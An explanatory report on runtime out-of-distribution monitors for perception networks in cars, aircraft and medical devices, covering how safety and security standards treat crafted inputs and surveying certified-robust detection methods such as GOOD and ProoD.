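In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) try to ensure that a safe fallback is available whenever the monitor raises an alarm. One of their examples is a drone that lands if its camera network becomes unreliable. Landing in a field is safe, but an alarm over a busy road could make the drone land in traffic.

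Their method works in four steps:

1. Engineers define a recovery set, which contains states where the system can remain safe without the network. For the drone, these are positions on the ground away from the road.
2. At every time step, the controller plans both its normal route and a fallback route into the recovery set. Both routes begin with the same action.
3. The controller takes that action only if the fallback route would stay safe despite the worst disturbances and perception errors that the engineers allowed for.
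4. After an alarm, the controller follows the fallback route it planned at the previous step.

In a simulation, the drone slowed down before the road until it had a safe landing place on the other side. A drone that waited for the alarm before planning its fallback came down on the road.

Because the fallback is safe whether or not the network has made an error, the guarantee also covers false alarms. The guarantee assumes that perception errors stay within the tolerated limit until the alarm and that the sensors used for the fallback remain accurate. A joint attack that prevents the monitor from raising an alarm breaks the first assumption.

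Sinha and colleagues also simulated an aircraft taxiing in changing weather, with a network trained only on images from clear mornings. An alarm made the aircraft brake to a stop. The team calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. False alarms were close to zero even when the team limited the miss rate to 5%. With a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would have failed if they had not braked.

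The limit on the miss rate depends on the calibration data:

P(monitor misses a perception fault) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV

Engineers choose the tolerance δ, and N is the number of calibration runs with a perception fault. TV measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much conditions at the time of a fault differ between calibration and operation. An attacker can create conditions that never occurred during calibration, which may make TV so large that the limit is useless. The method sets no corresponding limit on false alarms.

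The system cannot resume normal operation after an alarm, so a single forced alarm ends the mission. Stopping after an alarm is safe only according to the rules the engineers wrote. In the taxiing simulation, those rules required the aircraft to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, but an aircraft stopped on a runway can still be in danger if another is landing.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a reversible fallback. When a fast detector flags an anomaly, the robot enters a state from which it can either continue normally or follow a recovery plan. A slower language model then judges whether the anomaly is dangerous. A false alarm may therefore cause only a short delay, but an attacker could trigger the fast detector repeatedly or try to mislead the slower model.

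### When a false alarm is the lesser harm

In the illustrative safety calculation, risking needless stops to avoid hitting people is worthwhile when there is no attacker, as the monitor prevents 99 injuries in a million encounters. The number of false alarms that would cancel this benefit depends on how often a needless stop injures someone. If one in 10,000 does, the car would have to stop in almost every encounter before false alarms caused as many injuries as the monitor prevented. On a busy motorway, where the rate might be one in 100, false alarms in about 1% of encounters would be enough.

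An attacker can increase both the number of false alarms and the harm each one does. For example, a pattern placed just beyond a blind bend would make cars stop where following drivers have the least time to react. Because the attacker chooses the place and time, the average harm from a needless stop is as poor a guide to the risk from an attack as the average miss rate is.

The developer's reply is strongest when the fallback is safe wherever the alarm occurs and people can handle the number of alarms. Manual reading of scans meets both conditions if the hospital has enough radiologists. SMIRK's veto is not always safe, because it can leave a pedestrian without automatic braking.

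## Whether safety standards and regulations cover deliberate attack

A patterned jacket might stop SMIRK from braking for the pedestrian who wears it. The failure is a safety problem if the pedestrian just likes the pattern, but a security problem if someone designed the pattern to defeat the car, even though the camera receives the same image. In most industries, safety and security have different standards and teams.

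### Why safety and security have separate rules

Aviation has separate certification processes for safety, which deals with accidents, and security, which deals with people who try to cause harm. *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), by the US trade body Aerospace Industries Association, describes both. For safety, engineers assign software a Design Assurance Level based on how much harm an error could do, with level A for catastrophic effects. For security, they identify threats and assign a separate Security Assurance Level.

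The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives one reason for assessing safety and security risks separately in its 2025 guidance on medical device cybersecurity. Safety engineers estimate how often a hazard will occur, but past incidents are a poor guide to how often someone will attack, so security engineers assess how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. If a developer multiplies a well-supported miss rate for fog by a guess about attackers, the result is no more reliable than the guess.

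EASA, the European aviation regulator, warns that a machine-learning system's protection against attack may degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. A safety case that relied on this protection might need a new argument each time someone published an attack.

Crafted inputs don't fit well into this division between safety and security. A typical cyberattack involves stealing a password, forging a message or replacing a program, but a person who paints misleading lines on a road does none of these things. The camera, network and monitor all run as their developers built them, and the car crashes because the network cannot handle the scene. Both teams may set the case aside, the safety team because somebody caused the crash on purpose and the security team because nobody broke into the car.

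The security team is free to list painted lines as a threat, but to do so it has to know that the network is vulnerable to them, which inputs the monitor accepts, and what the car does after an alarm. The safety team is more likely to know these things.

### Driving: one standard for limitations, another for attacks

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), the SOTIF standard that SMIRK's developers followed, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken but the specification or performance of a function falls short, as when an emergency brake fails to recognize a pedestrian in heavy rain. The standard gives guidance on design, testing and activities during operation. It excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

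The exclusion in ISO 21448 depends on why an input occurs, even though the network's weakness may be the same in each case. Suppose a network misreads stop signs that have stickers on them. Under the standard, a developer should deal with stickers that people put there for fun or to advertise a band, but may disregard stickers placed to fool the car. The distinction has some logic, because the developer can photograph ordinary stickers and estimate how often they cause an error, whereas a designed sticker might cause one every time. But the standard therefore leaves out the more reliable way to trigger the same failure.

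ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the older standard for malfunctions of vehicle electronics. The specification applies to AI that performs a driving function or serves as a safety mechanism, so it would cover a learned monitor such as SMIRK's autoencoder. One chapter deals with measures during operation, including technical safety measures, data collection from vehicles on the road and regular re-evaluation of the safety argument.

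The specification gives principles for each project's argument because, according to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements. A developer still has to decide what miss rate is acceptable and justify that choice, much as under AMLAS.

ISO describes the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 as unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors, a list that does not mention attacks. An engineer could reasonably argue that a network that fails on a crafted image has an output insufficiency, and could test for it on that basis, but the scope statement does not make clear whether such testing is required. ISO marks both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, so its committee could clarify this.

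Two other documents cover attacks on cars. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the European Union, where it has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must have an approved cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to the vehicle, test the vehicle's protections, and take measures to detect and prevent attacks.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including false satellite-positioning signals and malicious messages from other vehicles. Such messages resemble the attack by Zhang and colleagues, in which a vehicle with a valid identity shared altered feature maps. The list does not include images crafted to mislead a perception network. However, the regulation also requires manufacturers to assess any other relevant risk, so an approval authority could ask about such images.

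ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, sets out a method that manufacturers often use to prepare for this approval. Applied to the jacket that might defeat SMIRK, it would go roughly as follows:

1. **Harm.** The team identifies what an attack could damage. Here it is the automatic braking, and the result is a collision with a pedestrian.
2. **Threat.** The team describes what an attacker might do, such as supplying a jacket that makes the monitor veto braking.
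3. **Severity.** It rates the consequences for safety, money, vehicle operation and privacy. A fatal collision gets the highest safety rating.
4. **Feasibility.** It works out the steps of the attack and considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment they take.
5. **Decision.** It combines severity and feasibility into a risk rating, then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

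SMIRK would score poorly on the inside knowledge an attacker needs, since anyone can download its software, and on the equipment needed, since a computer and a fabric printer might be enough. The attacker's brief opportunity at high speed would count in SMIRK's favour. The method can therefore handle a crafted input once somebody has thought of it.

However, the result is a rating such as "medium", while the safety case requires a miss rate. Two teams could complete both processes correctly without anyone checking whether a monitor's tested miss rate of 1% still holds when a pedestrian wears the jacket.

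### Aviation: monitoring and attacks in one document

EASA's guidance for machine learning, Concept Paper Issue 02, covers both monitoring and attacks. EASA published it in March 2024 for systems that assist people or work with them. The paper is not law, but EASA can refer to it when it agrees the certification terms of a particular project. It consists of numbered objectives, most of them with suggestions for how a developer might meet them:

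| Objective | What the developer should do | What it says about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-05 | Enable the system to monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution | Nothing |
| EXP-06 | Enable it to monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | Nothing |
| EXP-07 | Enable it to monitor whether confidence in the outputs stays at the specified level | Nothing |
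| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Suggests "adversarial" test cases alongside OOD ones |
| IS-01 | Identify security risks that affect safety | Requires AI-specific threats and suggests considering evasion |
| IS-02 | Document how the design reduces those risks | Covers the threats found under IS-01 |
| IS-03 | Verify that the protections work | Refers to LM-13 for evasion |

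EXP-05 comes close to requiring an OOD monitor. A check of altitude and speed would satisfy the part about range, but the part about distribution requires a way to detect unusual combinations or frequencies of inputs. Attacks appear only in the later objectives. The suggested means of meeting IS-01 include evasion as something the developer "could address", but the objective itself does not mention it.

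EASA describes evasion as a search for small input changes that cause large output changes. This describes an attack on the network, but only half of a joint attack on the network and its monitor, because the attacker also wants the monitor's output to stay the same. EASA's suggestions also include "oracle" attacks, in which someone submits crafted inputs and observes the results to learn about the model. An attacker who can see the monitor's alarms can learn from those too.

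IS-03 connects security to testing through LM-13, which concerns the trained model. If the monitor is also a trained model, such as an autoencoder, LM-13 applies to it too. A developer could then attack the network in one test and the monitor in another, and report good results for both, without looking for an image that defeats both at once. A monitor that compares brightness with fixed limits is not a trained model, so only the security objectives would cover it.

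EASA suggests testing the trained model on edge cases, OOD cases and adversarial cases. Under objective IMP-10, developers check robustness again after converting the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, but the suggested tests for this check include only edge cases and OOD cases. Conversion can change a network's arithmetic slightly, so an attack might work on one version and not on the other. A separate objective is to verify that conversion preserves the model's properties, which would help if developers choose robustness to attacks as one of those properties.

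EASA's paper gives better advice than the driving standards' scope statements on two of the four premises. On tested miss rates, it says that error estimates are averages, that developers should account for this, and that they should estimate failure probability conservatively. On independence, it tells developers who duplicate a function to check that the supposedly independent components make uncorrelated errors. This check could reveal natural overlaps, but neither piece of advice would rule out a joint attack.

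A developer also cannot use a monitor to make up for missing security work. EASA allows extra protective measures where a developer can only partly explain a network or assure how it learned, but not to compensate for gaps in the safety assessment or the security objectives. An OOD monitor that rarely misses fog would therefore not excuse a developer from meeting IS-01 to IS-03.

EASA acknowledges that no recognized protection has proved effective in every case. It therefore wants systems to fail safely and securely when they meet a new kind of attack. This is reasonable advice, but it assumes that something detects the failure. If the monitor doesn't raise an alarm, the system has nothing to trigger its fallback. In a false-alarm attack, the attacker intends to trigger the fallback.

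Europe's certification rules for aircraft security may not cover attacks through the camera. The rules address what EASA calls "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft or ground systems, which suggests someone who sends data or signals. A pattern painted on a taxiway reaches the aircraft as light, although a lawyer might argue that it interacts with an electronic system because it changes what the camera records. EASA's description of evasion has no such restriction, because it refers to the algorithm's inputs, but it also refers to small changes, and a painted pattern can be large.

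### The industry's complaint about aviation standards

Manufacturers usually need more detail than EASA's objectives provide, and they get it from industry standards. Two working groups, SAE International's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association complained that this work covered unintentional errors but not attacks. Its authors, from GE Aerospace, Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman, asked the groups to include security in the first issue. They warned that manufacturers might otherwise be unable to show that their systems met security requirements, in which case regulators could refuse approval.

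Their list of threats includes "model bypassing", in which an attacker creates conditions that keep the system from using the model. They do not mention runtime monitors, but a false-alarm attack that makes a monitor switch off the network seems to fit the description.

The groups did not change the first issue. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) list information security and human factors as out of scope. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft that month. EUROCAE also listed a separate report on information security concerns for AI, which it aimed to publish by the end of 2026. That report may lead to requirements later, but manufacturers cannot certify a system against an assessment of concerns.

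According to the slides, the standard's first issue also goes no higher than Design Assurance Level C, which aircraft engineers use for failures with major effects. Hazardous failures require level B, and catastrophic failures require level A. Cima and colleagues classify the unannounced loss of camera-based traffic detection as hazardous or catastrophic, so the network in such a system would probably fall outside the standard unless the rest of the design reduced its share of the risk.

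The groups' decision to leave out security is defensible, because an agreed standard for ordinary errors is useful on its own and settling both might have taken years longer. But the first manufacturers to use the standard will have to work out their own tests for attacks and persuade a regulator to accept them.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules; and advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. With nobody on board to take over, the fallback after an alarm has to be safe without human help.

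In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions to ask a company that wants approval for an AI system. One is how the company will detect and manage data drift, cyber threats and misuse after deployment. To answer it, a company would have to consider natural shift and attacks together. However, the question is only a suggestion for early discussions, and it concerns operation rather than the evidence needed for approval.

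### Medicine: security as part of device safety

The FDA separates safety and security less sharply than ISO's driving standards do. Its 2025 cybersecurity guidance treats security as part of a device's safety, although it recommends a separate risk assessment for each. It also recommends that manufacturers describe possible threats and test their devices against them, including by trying to break in. The guidance is not binding, but US law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA information about the devices' security before selling them.

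In January 2025, the FDA also issued draft guidance on devices that use AI. The threats it lists include evasion, where someone alters an input so that the model gives a wrong result. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack.

The draft recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor for changes in performance after sale, for example because a hospital's patients or scanners have changed. This monitoring looks for trends across many patients, so it could miss a single altered scan, which an OOD monitor would need to catch. The draft treats this monitoring and evasion as separate topics, so a manufacturer could address each without testing whether an attacker can stop an OOD monitor from raising an alarm.

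Some of the attackers in Finlayson and colleagues' examples would be hard to address through device regulation. The dermatologist is allowed to submit photographs, so a threat assessment focused on outsiders could overlook him. An insurer's network that only checks claims might not count as a medical device, in which case the FDA's guidance would not apply to it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

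The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, explicitly covers inputs designed to make a model err. Its Article 15 deals with the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. One paragraph requires resilience to errors and faults, which developers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A monitor with a fallback would be one example. The next paragraph requires resilience to attacks. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including those that use such inputs.

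The article therefore covers both safety and security, but it does not explicitly require the redundancy in one paragraph to withstand the attacks in the other. A developer could address the redundancy paragraph with an OOD monitor and the attack paragraph with adversarial training of the network, even if one altered image defeats both the monitor and the network. A stricter reading is also possible, in which evidence from fog and rain cannot show that the monitor is an appropriate measure if the developer relies on it to detect attacks.

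The security paragraph concerns "unauthorised third parties", which describes a stranger who puts stickers on road signs. It is less clear whether the phrase describes a doctor who is authorised to use a diagnostic system but submits altered images to it. A court would have to decide whether what matters is the doctor's permission to use the system or the lack of permission to falsify its results.

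How far Article 15 reaches depends on the sector:

- **Medical devices.** Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 applies directly to AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs approval from an outside body. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would make the Act reach medical devices indirectly, as it does cars and aircraft.
- **Cars.** Article 15 does not bind manufacturers directly. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components.
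- **Aircraft.** The Act works the same way here, through its Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation.

EASA has begun to turn the Act into aviation rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes them as general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist or cooperate with people. The comment period ended in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation.

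Because Article 15 names crafted inputs, EASA has to take them into account, which it could do in the AI specifications or in aviation's existing security rules. EASA's plan for this work lists the EU regulation on information security in aviation organizations among those affected. Covering attacks in the security rules would be consistent with current practice, but the attacks and the monitor's miss rate would again be in separate sets of documents.

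### The postponement and the draft security standard

The EU has delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends both the Act and the basic aviation regulation, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

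For cars and aircraft, the date new sector rules take effect matters more. In December 2026, UN Regulation 155 therefore requires a car maker to manage cybersecurity, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not require it to protect its perception network from crafted images.

The delay gives standards bodies time to say what Article 15 means in practice. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, covers the article's security paragraph. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. If the Commission then accepts it as an official standard for the Act, manufacturers who follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

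The draft has separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling adversarial attacks. An OOD monitor could serve as a detection measure, and its fallback as the response. The part on testing covers choosing the relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker knows, with further sections on combined tests, red-team tests and pass criteria.

The section on the attacker's knowledge could matter for monitors because, as Yao and colleagues showed, a detector can catch almost every ordinary attack but miss most attacks whose features resemble those of normal inputs. If a manufacturer reports results only for ordinary attacks, a reviewer who sees the assumption about the attacker's knowledge beside those results can ask whether the attacker expected a monitor.

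However, where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets manufacturers use another measure if they justify it in their technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC also states that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, so a certificate of compliance provides little information about the worst-case miss rate. The draft covers only security and is meant to work with other standards, so someone still has to incorporate its test results into the safety argument.

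### Whether compliance requires an attack on the monitor

The table compares the main documents as they stand in December 2026, except where it gives an earlier date:

| Document | Monitoring | Crafted inputs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Activities during operation | Excluded as a cybersecurity threat | Voluntary, due for revision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Measures during operation, including learned safety mechanisms | Not in the scope statement | Voluntary, due for revision |
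| ISO/SAE 21434 | No specific role for OOD monitors | Covered if the team identifies them | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 155 | Detection of cyberattacks | Not listed, but may be another relevant risk | In force |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Inputs, outputs and confidence | Suggested tests of the trained model | Guidance |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Performance after sale | Named as a threat | Draft of January 2025 |
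| AI Act, Article 15 | Possible form of redundancy or attack detection | Named in the law | High-risk duties postponed |
| prEN 18282 | Possible detection measure | Testing with a stated attacker | Draft |

None of these documents explicitly requires testing against a joint attack on the network and its OOD monitor, but several could lead to such a test. If a risk assessment under UN Regulation 155 or EASA's IS-01 identifies a joint attack as a serious threat, the manufacturer has to reduce the risk and check that its protection works. Whether this happens depends on who writes the list of threats. A team that knows the monitor only as a safety component may leave the joint attack off the list, and an assessor who follows the document may not notice the omission.

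Regulators have good reason not to prescribe particular attacks. A rule that required PGD with a limit of eight brightness levels would soon be out of date, and manufacturers would train their systems to pass that one test. A rule could instead require an adaptive attack on the complete system, without naming the method, and a report of how often the network errs while the monitor raises no alarm. That requirement would still make sense after researchers replaced PGD with a stronger attack.

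## What a safety case can still claim

Current rules seldom force a developer to test a monitor against someone who targets it, so the developer has to decide what to claim for it. "The monitor detects unfamiliar inputs with a miss rate of 1%" is too broad if people may craft those inputs. There are four ways to restate it:

| Restated claim | Premises it repairs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The miss rate holds if nobody attacks | None, but readers can see the gap | Somebody may attack |
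| No change within a stated budget can silence the monitor | Tested miss rates hold in operation, up to that budget | A real attacker may exceed the budget |
| A separate measurement would contradict a false output | Monitor and network fail independently | A suitable measurement may not exist |
| A described attacker succeeds in less than a stated share of attempts | Miss rates, joint failures and the fallback, if the tests cover the whole system | Someone may invent a better attack |

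None of them makes dangerous inputs look unfamiliar. The last two rely less on dangerous inputs looking unfamiliar, because they concern wrong outputs rather than novelty.

### Assuming that nobody attacks

The easiest option is to state in the argument that it assumes no attacks. SMIRK's safety case already records one assumption at the top of its tree, that engineers correctly defined the safety requirements they assigned to the learned component. Engineers could add another assumption that nobody designs an object or a garment to mislead the camera. Borg and colleagues explain in their description of the driving standard that they left attacks out, but the requirement to reject unfamiliar input does not include this condition. An engineer who reuses the requirement and its test results could easily overlook the exclusion.

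The assumption is reasonable where access is controlled, such as in a warehouse closed to visitors. Making it does not reduce accuracy, and the measured miss rate for fog remains as useful as before. Lorenz and colleagues take the view that resisting adaptive attacks need not be the ultimate goal of OOD detection, which also supports the assumption. They observe that detectors tend to do well on either natural shift or attacks, but rarely on both. A developer who insisted on both might therefore get a monitor that is worse at detecting fog.

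On a public road, the assumption that no one will attack the monitor depends on strangers whom the developer cannot test or control. Once someone publishes a working attack, the safety case can no longer rely on that assumption, and it has no figure for how often the attack succeeds. Someone should therefore be responsible for watching for attacks and withdrawing the claim if one appears.

### Proving a bound on the score

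For small changes to the image, a developer can replace the assumption with a proof. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) describes how to train classifiers whose confidence on an unfamiliar image provably stays low under any pixel changes within the attacker's budget. An alarm triggered by low confidence then goes off for every such altered version of that image.

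The proof uses interval bound propagation:

1. A program replaces each pixel value with a range. With a budget of ε = 0.01, a value of 0.50 becomes 0.49 to 0.51.
2. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the next layer could take.
3. It repeats this for every layer up to the output.
4. From the final ranges, it calculates the highest confidence that any class could receive.

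Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 0.5 from two pixels, a = 0.50 and b = 0.40, which gives 0.30. If the budget lets each pixel change by at most 0.01, the neuron's value can rise to 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.39 + 0.5 = 0.35 or fall to 0.25. Bounds calculated this way always hold, but they may be too wide, because the method lets every neuron reach its extreme at once, though there may be no single image that causes this. The excess width grows from layer to layer. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore made the bound part of the training in a method they called GOOD, using millions of small photographs as unfamiliar examples.

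In one example, the familiar images are CIFAR-10 photographs and the unfamiliar image shows a chimpanzee. Changing each pixel by up to 0.01 cannot raise the network's confidence in any class to 22.7%. A completely uncertain network would assign 10% to each of the ten classes.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, moved the proof into a small separate network. This discriminator estimates the probability d(x) that an image is familiar. Their system, ProoD, combines it with the confidence k(x) of an ordinary classifier with K classes:

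c(x) = k(x) × d(x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

Since k(x) can't exceed 1, the combined confidence c(x) is at most d(x) × (K − 1)/K + 1/K. For example, if no permitted change can raise d(x) above 0.2, the confidence of a ten-class system can't exceed 0.28. The classifier can be any size, because only the discriminator needs a proof.

The next table gives the cost in ordinary accuracy and the guaranteed AUROC, a value below which no attack on the unfamiliar test images within the budget can push the detector:

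| Method | Familiar / unfamiliar images | Budget ε | Accuracy, ordinary → certified | AUROC, no attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 95.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| GOOD | Handwritten digits / letters | 0.3 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| GOOD | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% → 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 95.0% → 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.1% |
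| ProoD | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 77.4% → 77.2% | 76.6% | 17.3% |
| ProoD | Animals / flowers | 0.01 | 96.3% → 97.3% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

A budget of 0.01 is about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. GOOD loses accuracy because it needs a shallow network, since its bounds become useless in deep ones. The accuracy column hides this loss because Bitterwolf and colleagues compared GOOD with an equally shallow ordinary network. Meinke and colleagues got 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a standard deeper network, and their attempts to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 never reached 25%. ProoD avoids most of this loss. A developer can even attach its discriminator to an existing classifier without retraining it, although the guarantee for flowers then falls from 57.5% to 50.1%.

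The best argument for a proof is that it doesn't depend on the tester's skill. Meinke and colleagues retrained two earlier defences without proofs, ACET and ATOM, and attacked them with several improved methods. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, ACET's AUROC fell to 4.0% and ATOM's to 21.7%. Both defences were much weaker than published tests had suggested. The same attacks lowered ProoD's AUROC to 46.8%, and its proof rules out anything below 46.1%, so its worst case is known almost exactly. The gap between the attack result and the guarantee can also be wide. On digits and letters, the strongest attack lowered GOOD's AUROC to 53.8%, but the proof guarantees only 3.3%, and the true worst case could be anywhere in between.

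### From a guaranteed AUROC to a miss rate

A safety case needs a miss rate at a particular threshold, and a guaranteed AUROC may not give a useful limit on that rate. If the threshold passes 95% of familiar images, a monitor with an AUROC of 46% could still miss every altered image. Meinke and colleagues reported in 2021 that no existing method, including theirs, could prove a meaningful limit on this miss rate.

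GOOD's result on house numbers seems to be an exception. The monitor rates every missed image as more familiar than the 5% of familiar images that raise an alarm, so a miss rate of m limits the AUROC to at most 1 − 0.05m. A guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% therefore implies a miss rate of at most 38%. That is a real guarantee, but a developer would struggle to base a safety case on it, and telling house numbers from photographs of animals and vehicles is an easy task.

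Developers could get a better figure by calculating the bound for each test image at the threshold they plan to use. Suppose they have 1,000 unfamiliar images, an attack succeeds on 700, and the proof covers 120. The worst-case miss rate on this set is then between 70% and 88%. They still need the statistical argument from ordinary testing to extend the result to images outside the test.

A later method certifies a different kind of budget. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, average a classifier's output over many copies of the image with random noise of strength σ. For each class, the averaged confidence G can rise only gradually as the image changes:

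G(x + δ) ≤ G(x) + √(2/π) × ‖δ‖₂ / σ

The bound applies to any classifier without special training, but it grows quickly with the size of the change to the image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by one brightness level gives an ℓ2 size of about 0.22. With σ = 0.25, the confidence could rise by as much as 0.69, so an image with a harmless confidence of 0.20 could reach 0.89.

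Franco and colleagues also point out that the guarantee covers only the averaged classifier, not the original. It holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the program has to estimate the average from samples. A reliable estimate takes many samples, which is a serious problem for a car that has a tenth of a second per image. Their full system, DISTRO, adds a network that removes noise from the image and keeps a certified discriminator like ProoD's. They report average improvements over earlier approaches of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100 across their detection measures.

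### A proof about false alarms

A monitor can be "provably robust" without offering any protection against evasion. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) gives an example for monitors that record neuron activity, including the box monitor, which stores a range of values for each neuron. Cheng's version uses interval bound propagation to calculate the values each neuron could reach if every pixel value in a training image changed by up to Δ, and widens the stored ranges to include them. An input within Δ of a training image therefore never raises an alarm.

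This limits false-alarm attacks, but only near images in the training set. A new photograph of an ordinary street will rarely match a training image to within a few brightness levels at every pixel. Cheng also allows engineers to measure closeness at a hidden layer, where two pictures of similar streets may well be close. But a small change to the pixels can cause a large change at that layer, so this version does not limit what an attacker can do by changing pixels.

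The guarantee helps the attacker in a joint attack. If a change smaller than Δ makes the network misread a training image, the proof ensures that the monitor raises no alarm. The proof is correct, but citing it in a safety case as evidence of resistance to evasion would reverse its meaning.

Cheng designed the method to reduce nuisance alarms, and on a laboratory race track it cut the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten images a second, that is about 45 false alarms an hour instead of 223. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. The method doesn't alter the driving network, so its accuracy doesn't change. But wider ranges may also admit more unfamiliar inputs, and Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave a warning.

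### Why claims of strong detectors deserve suspicion

GOOD and ProoD don't cover the most common joint attack either. Their proofs cover only altered versions of unfamiliar images, while an attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign alters a familiar one. Meinke and colleagues chose to leave out altered familiar images, partly because robustness around them usually reduces ordinary accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that a classifier with certified robustness around familiar CIFAR-10 images, against changes of only two brightness levels, was 71.2% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 90.1% for GOOD.

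A developer might hope to avoid that price by detecting altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (2022), which Lorenz and colleagues cite, shows why this hope is usually misplaced. Consider a network with a detector that meets two conditions for a given image x:

- It accepts the unaltered image and labels it correctly.
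- For every altered version within a distance ε, it either raises an alarm or gives the correct label.

Anyone with such a system could build a classifier that never needs an alarm and resists changes of up to ε/2:

1. The classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from the original x.
2. It searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x is among them.
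3. It outputs the network's label for the accepted image.

The accepted image is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x, so the accepted image is within ε of x and the second condition guarantees that its label is correct. If the detector meets both conditions for 90% of images, the new classifier is right on at least those images.

If a paper reports that its detector protects 90% of CIFAR-10 images against any change of eight brightness levels, the result implies a classifier that labels 90% correctly under any change of four levels. If the best known robust classifiers are far below that, either the result is a breakthrough in classification or the attacks used to test the detector were too weak. An assessor can make this comparison without running an experiment.

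The argument doesn't produce a usable classifier, because the perturbation budget halves and the search in step 2 would take far too long to run. A fast robust detector might therefore exist where no fast robust classifier does. The result also concerns only worst-case protection. A detector that catches 99% of images from one particular attack, which is a common kind of result, implies nothing about robust classification. The argument also doesn't apply directly to evasion attacks on images of unknown objects, because those images have no correct label among the network's classes. This helps explain why GOOD and ProoD could give provable guarantees for unfamiliar images with little loss of accuracy.

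The proofs so far are also about classifiers and limited changes to each pixel. They don't cover object detectors, a printed pattern that completely changes part of the image, or what the vehicle does after the alarm.

### Adding a check on another path

A check based on a different measurement needs no limit on pixel changes. Its value depends heavily on whether that measurement can contradict the network, as the aviation examples showed. SMIRK's radar might provide such a measurement. It measures the distance to an object, which can be used with the camera's published dimensions to calculate the object's height. At 50 metres, a person 1.75 metres tall covers about 31 pixels vertically, while a 75-centimetre traffic cone covers about 13. A rule could reject detections whose height is implausible for a pedestrian, and SMIRK already has a component for such common-sense rules.

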